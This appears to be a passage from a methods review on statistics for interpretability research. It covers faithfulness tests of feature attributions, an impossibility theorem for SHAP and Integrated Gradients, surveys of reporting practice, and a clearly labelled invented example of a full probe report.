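A more direct test, often called faithfulness correlation, is to remove or change each unit and correlate the measured effects with the attributions. A second statistic compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output they are supposed to explain. The two statistics can disagree completely, as in this invented case where the effects of four units add up to a change of 10.

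| Unit | Measured effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Correlation with measured effect | | 1 | −1 |

An attribution method's ranking of units and the share of the output change it accounts for need separate checks, because a method can rank the units perfectly but account for only 10% of the change, or account for all of it but rank the units backwards. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are designed so that their attributions add up to the full change, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such methods pass the second check trivially. Removing the top-ranked units together and measuring how far the output falls is more informative.

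A low faithfulness correlation doesn't always mean the attribution is wrong, because backup pathways can hide a unit's effect. If either of two units is enough to raise the output by 10, SHAP assigns 5 to each, but removing just one has a measured effect of 0. Both numbers are correct, because SHAP splits the units' joint effect between them.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features, and attributed each probe's output to those features. They then increased the activation of each of 116 features and measured the change in the model's own log-odds of "wonderful" against "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the attributions,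 averaged over reviews, and the measured effects, first ignoring their signs and then including them.

| Attribution | Size only | With sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above were significant after correction for multiple tests. The gradient-based methods and SHAP agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network probe), so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they describe the model correctly.

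These results are not all due to SHAP, for two reasons. First, the attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions change the language model's output, so even a perfect account of the probe could predict the interventions' effects badly. Second, averaging SHAP values removes their sign. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average, and these differences cancel out over many reviews. The raw weights keep their sign, which probably explains why they did best in the last column.

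Attributions for single sentences avoid averaging across sentences, but their correlation with the effect of removing a feature depends on which features are included. For the linear probe, the correlation with the size of that effect was 0.41 over all the candidate features and 0.20 over only those active in the sentence. For the neural network probe, it fell from 0.35 to 0.08. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, so much of the higher correlation came from distinguishing active features from inactive ones.

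*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the effects of editing tokens in two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between attributions and editing effects was lower over all tokens in ten examples than in the main analysis, which included fewer candidates. This is probably because most tokens had attributions near zero and noise dominated their measured effects. A faithfulness correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the units or tokens were chosen.

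Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment in known places. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, attributions had an AUC of 0.79 for identifying the features whose activations had changed. The AUC was 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted the sentiment word. Attribution may therefore miss a concept whose absence drives the output.

Correlations can be much higher when the attribution describes the network's own computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) estimates how strongly features in an image generator influence one another, then removes features one at a time to check the estimates. The average rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.68, and the paper cites 0.72 for a language model. These correlations ignore signs, so they support claims about which features interact, but not about whether one feature raises or lowers another.

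Size was also easier to predict than direction in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether attributions from an open language model can explain a closed one. When the same sentence was deleted from a yes-or-no question, the size of the resulting change in activations agreed well across models (r² = 0.86), but whether the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" agreed much less (r² = 0.20). The median agreement between attributions was 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for single words, so an attribution in one model is weak evidence about which words matter in another.

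### An impossibility result

Researchers often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing a feature would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
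- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

A feature's attribution does not determine whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0, and its output is 3 at 1 and 0 at 0. The output could rise steadily from 0 to 3 and keep rising, or it could climb to 4 at 0.8 and then fall, passing through 3 at 1. Increasing the feature above 1 would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, but completeness fixes the attribution at 3 in both.

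The theorem considers any two ways the output might behave near the input, and any rule that chooses between them using only the attribution. The rule's accuracy on each behaviour is its lowest probability of being right over all models that behave that way. Then

accuracy on the first behaviour + accuracy on the second ≤ 1

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour nearby with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

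This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions fail for a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that errors were common in the average case. For curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

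The theorem has exceptions. In a linear model, attributions reveal the effect of changing a feature, and in any smooth model, the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, the researcher can run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of ten features with over 90% probability, if the output can't change too steeply. The theorem doesn't cover TCAV, because directional derivatives don't add up to the output. However, a derivative describes only very small changes, so a high TCAV score doesn't show that adding a realistic amount of the concept would raise the output.

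## How results are reported and what a full report contains

Researchers who claim that a network represents a concept rarely use the same measures. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 19 studies that evaluate explanations of single units and found about a dozen measures in use, "often without justification". Some studies give the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, while others give an AUC, a correlation or a difference in mean activation. Only six used F1, intersection over union or correlation on an ordinary sample, which are the measures in the table that passed both label tests. The studies also take their labels from different sources, such as annotated datasets, paid raters and language models, and score whole inputs, single tokens or pixels, so a score of 0.8 for a neuron can mean quite different things in two papers.

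### Surveys of reporting practice

Surveys of interpretability papers mostly describe what the papers claim. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 17% proposed a new evaluation metric and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The answers also indicated that 56% tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour. These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

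They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Eight had assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often describe correlational evidence as if it came from an intervention. They are stricter about probes than many authors. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they accept that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model "represents" refusal there. If removing a group of components changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, they accept that the removal had an effect, but not that the behaviour depends on those components alone. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification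 Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited ten papers, two of them on probing, and found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims.

Counts of how many papers report confidence intervals and baselines are easier to find in neighbouring fields than in interpretability research. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) reviewed machine-learning papers and found that 32% gave confidence intervals, 3% formally tested differences and 91% had no random-guessing baseline. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found confidence intervals in one of 221 papers on outlining structures in medical images. Interpretability research may not be much better. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by AI agents, found that missing significance tests were the most common reason a report's conclusions did not match its results.

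The choice of metric matters most for rare concepts. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences. Among the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, 55.8% reported accuracy for binary classifiers and 8.7% reported AUPRC. At CHIL, a health conference, 27.7% reported AUPRC, perhaps because many medical conditions are rare. Researchers who probe for rare concepts have the same reason to report it.

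### A study with repeated measurements

*Don't Ask*, the steering study with 32 combinations of model and concept, is a good example of fuller reporting. It mainly tested whether a language model's ratings of its own state match what a probe finds in its activations. Eight models each held a ten-turn conversation on each of 100 topics. At every turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, the model was asked to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. The study compared each rating with the probe's scores before the question and at the start of the answer.

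Ten turns from one conversation are not independent, so the study used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each conversation and topic its own adjustment:

rating = model's average + trend over turns + slope × probe score + conversation effects + topic effect + error

The study expresses the slope in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the probe score. With only one predictor and no grouping, this slope would equal r. Averaged over the models, the slopes for the four concepts ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 before the question and from 0.09 to 0.33 afterwards. The probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 13.6% afterwards, but these averages include only the combinations with a positive and significant relation (13 before the question and 19 afterwards). Both percentages therefore overstate the typical relation, and they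 describe different sets of combinations. The slopes give a fairer comparison because they include all the combinations.

For statistics that don't come directly from the regression, the study calculated intervals by resampling topics. Each resample drew 100 topics with replacement and kept every turn of all eight models' conversations on each topic. This preserves the dependence between turns and between models. The intervals cover uncertainty about other topics but not about other models, so the study presents its averages as describing only the eight models tested.

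A claim about language models in general needs a wider interval than a claim about only the models tested. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests how well interpretability tools transfer between pairs of models. Because each model appears in many pairs, resampling models gave intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs.

Standardised effects also depend on which SD the researcher uses. In *Don't Ask*, asking for a rating shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 SDs, measured against the usual spread at the start of the next response. Scores after the question typically varied only a fifth as much, so the same shift would be about 15 SDs if measured against that smaller spread. Original units avoid this ambiguity when readers understand them, as in the finding that steering changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the 0–9 scale.

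The study also reports that its probe separations (d = 1.54 to d = 6.29) are optimistic, because the same texts were used to choose the layer and calculate d. Its steering control is less complete, since only two of the eight models were compared with random directions. In those two models, the probe's effect exceeded all 20 random ones for four of eight combinations.

### The Dead Salmons workflow

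*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a reporting procedure for interpretability research in general. Researchers first declare the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. For sentiment, these could be reviews from one website, linear probes and log loss. They then report the best explanation's remaining error, how uncertain that result is and how it compares with null baselines. Finally, they state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives they have not ruled out.

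The procedure also includes checking whether several explanations fit equally well, which can happen when a network has backup pathways. If they do, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until another experiment distinguishes between them.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical triage, matches its uncertainty methods to its statistics: resampling for the AUC of probes, an interval designed for proportions, and a paired test for interventions on the same cases. The reported uncertainty should also cover random choices in the analysis. When *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* fitted a transfer between models with only ten exam questions, average performance ranged from 14% to 65% of the original across five random seeds, so a paper with one seed could have reported either figure.

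The null baseline is also an estimate, so it has its own error. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes models for signs that they trained on benchmark questions, and its baseline's SD was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation test. If the two sources of error are independent, including both makes the null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide. A result two SDs from zero under the permutation test alone would then be only 1.1 to 1.2 SDs from zero.

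A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports error reduction, the share of a shuffled-label probe's error that the real probe removes. Error reduction is easier to interpret than an error in degrees, but it is inflated when the shuffled-label probe overfits. If that probe's squared error is 1.5 times the variance of the label, a real probe that does no better than always guessing the average still gets an error reduction of 0.33. The report should therefore give both probes' errors as well as the error reduction.

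Researchers also need to disclose which methods they tried and how they chose among them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used one set of items to develop its methods, a second to make the remaining choices and a third for a single final test. It reports all three methods, including the two that were abandoned. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) adds that researchers should fit and select a probe by the score they report. Its original neural network probe was selected by accuracy even though log loss was a main outcome, so the study repeated the analysis. It also lists what remains uncertain under each of its reporting requirements.

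The Dead Salmons paper argues that its procedure is computationally feasible even for large models. Researchers don't need to retrain the model, they can reuse stored activations for resampling, and many null baselines need at most one extra run. Twenty random draws are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, at least for a single layer chosen in advance.

The paper exempts exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. Its mathematical notation is optional. The exemption for exploration is reasonable, since a researcher looking for ideas shouldn't need 100 random networks for each idea. But a researcher who tries many layers and prompts and publishes the best result is still exploring, and should either say so or test that result on new data.

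Moshkovitz and colleagues instead prioritize explanations that help someone complete a task, such as finding a bug, and they want more user studies. The Dead Salmons paper responds to this kind of view that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives without a null baseline. The disagreement matters less for claims about representation, because Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to help users, not research into how networks work.

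### Simplicity and context

Simpler statistics may also be preferable to mixed-effects models, because many readers of interpretability papers don't know these models, and mistakes are harder to notice in an unfamiliar analysis. For the self-report data, a simpler approach would be to calculate the correlation between rating and probe score within each conversation, then report the average correlation and how many were positive.

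The simple analysis could be misleading here because the probe scores for wellbeing fell over the conversations while the ratings rose, which would push the correlations down. After adjustment for these trends, the relation between scores and ratings before the question was positive in all eight models. Subtracting each turn's average from both variables first would remove the average trends and keep the analysis easy to follow. A simple method is preferable when it answers the same question, but it should not ignore dependence between observations.

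Researchers also disagree about how much an effect size means by itself. A probe that reads one token has a harder task than one that averages over a whole response, so an AUC of 0.75 for the first may be more impressive than 0.85 for the second. Researchers should therefore report what they averaged, how varied the texts were and how clear-cut the examples were.

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" are a problem because effect sizes depend on context. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for r, as conventions for cases where researchers had no better basis for judging an effect. For activations, the two sets of thresholds can give the same result different labels. A "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to a "medium" r of 0.37 if half of the texts contain the concept. If 10% of the texts contain it, r is 0.23, which is "small", and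 if 1% do, r is 0.08, which is below the threshold for "small".

The labels don't distinguish well between probes either. All 32 probes in *Don't Ask* have a "large" d, although the corresponding AUC ranges from about 0.86 to almost 1 if the scores are normally distributed. Comparing d with similar measurements is more informative. For example, a researcher could report that a concept's d is higher than that of 80 out of 100 other concepts at the same layer, using the same kind of probe and the same amount of data.

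### An invented report

In this invented example, a researcher tests whether a language model represents sarcasm in film reviews. One review in ten is sarcastic, and a probe separates sarcastic reviews from the rest with d = 2. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal SDs, all the numbers below describe the same probe.

| Number reported alone | Likely impression |
|---|---|
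| d = 2.0 | Huge, at two and a half times Cohen's threshold for "large" |
| AUC = 0.92 | Very good separation |
| Accuracy = 93% | Excellent, although always answering "not sarcastic" scores 90% |
| AUPRC = 0.67 | Mediocre, although chance is 0.10 |
| r = 0.51 | Barely "large" |
| r² = 0.26 | Weak, with three quarters of the variance unexplained |
| 37% of flagged reviews are sarcastic | A poor detector |

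The accuracy is for the best possible threshold, and the last row is for a threshold halfway between the group means. A researcher who reported only one of these numbers could make the probe look excellent or poor. A fuller report would look like this:

| Part of the report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Claim | The activations contain linearly decodable information about sarcasm, and the direction can affect the model's output |
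| Data | 10,000 reviews of 500 films, 10% sarcastic |
| Split | 300 films for training, 100 for choosing the layer and penalty, 100 for one final test (2,000 reviews, 200 of them sarcastic) |
| Search | 32 layers and two token positions |
| Decoding | d = 2.0; AUC = 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.95 from resampling films; r = 0.51 at a base rate of 10% |
| Controls | AUC of 0.50 with shuffled labels, 0.80 from word counts, and 0.78 on average from 20 untrained networks |
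| Possible confound | AUC of 0.89 among reviews without exclamation marks |
| Encoding share | Sarcasm explains 0.3% of the layer's variance, or 1.0% without the first principal component; shuffled labels explain 0.05% |
| Intervention | Adding the mean difference to the activations for sincere praise lowers the log-odds of "good" against "bad" by 1.2 (95% interval 0.9 to 1.5); random directions of equal length typically change them by 0.2 |
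| Share of full effect | 30% of the change from swapping in the whole activation of a matched sarcastic review |

The controls most change how strong the result looks. An AUC of 0.92 is much better than chance, but a probe using word counts alone reaches 0.80 (d = 1.2), so the gap of 0.12 between the two AUCs is the fairer summary. This gap needs its own interval, which the researcher can calculate by resampling the same films for both probes.

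The encoding share shows that sarcasm accounts for very little of the layer's variation, so calling this a "sarcasm layer" would be wrong. The intervention has a clear effect compared with random directions, but most of the effect of swapping the whole activation comes from something other than this direction. The intervention also shows only what happens when the researcher adds the direction, not how much the model normally relies on it.

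An abstract has room for perhaps two of these results. For the claim in the table, the best choice would be the AUC with its word-count control and the intervention effect with its random baseline. If the researcher wanted to sell the probe as a sarcasm filter, the abstract should instead give the share of flagged reviews that are sarcastic and the share of sarcastic reviews that the filter flags, both at the threshold its users would set.
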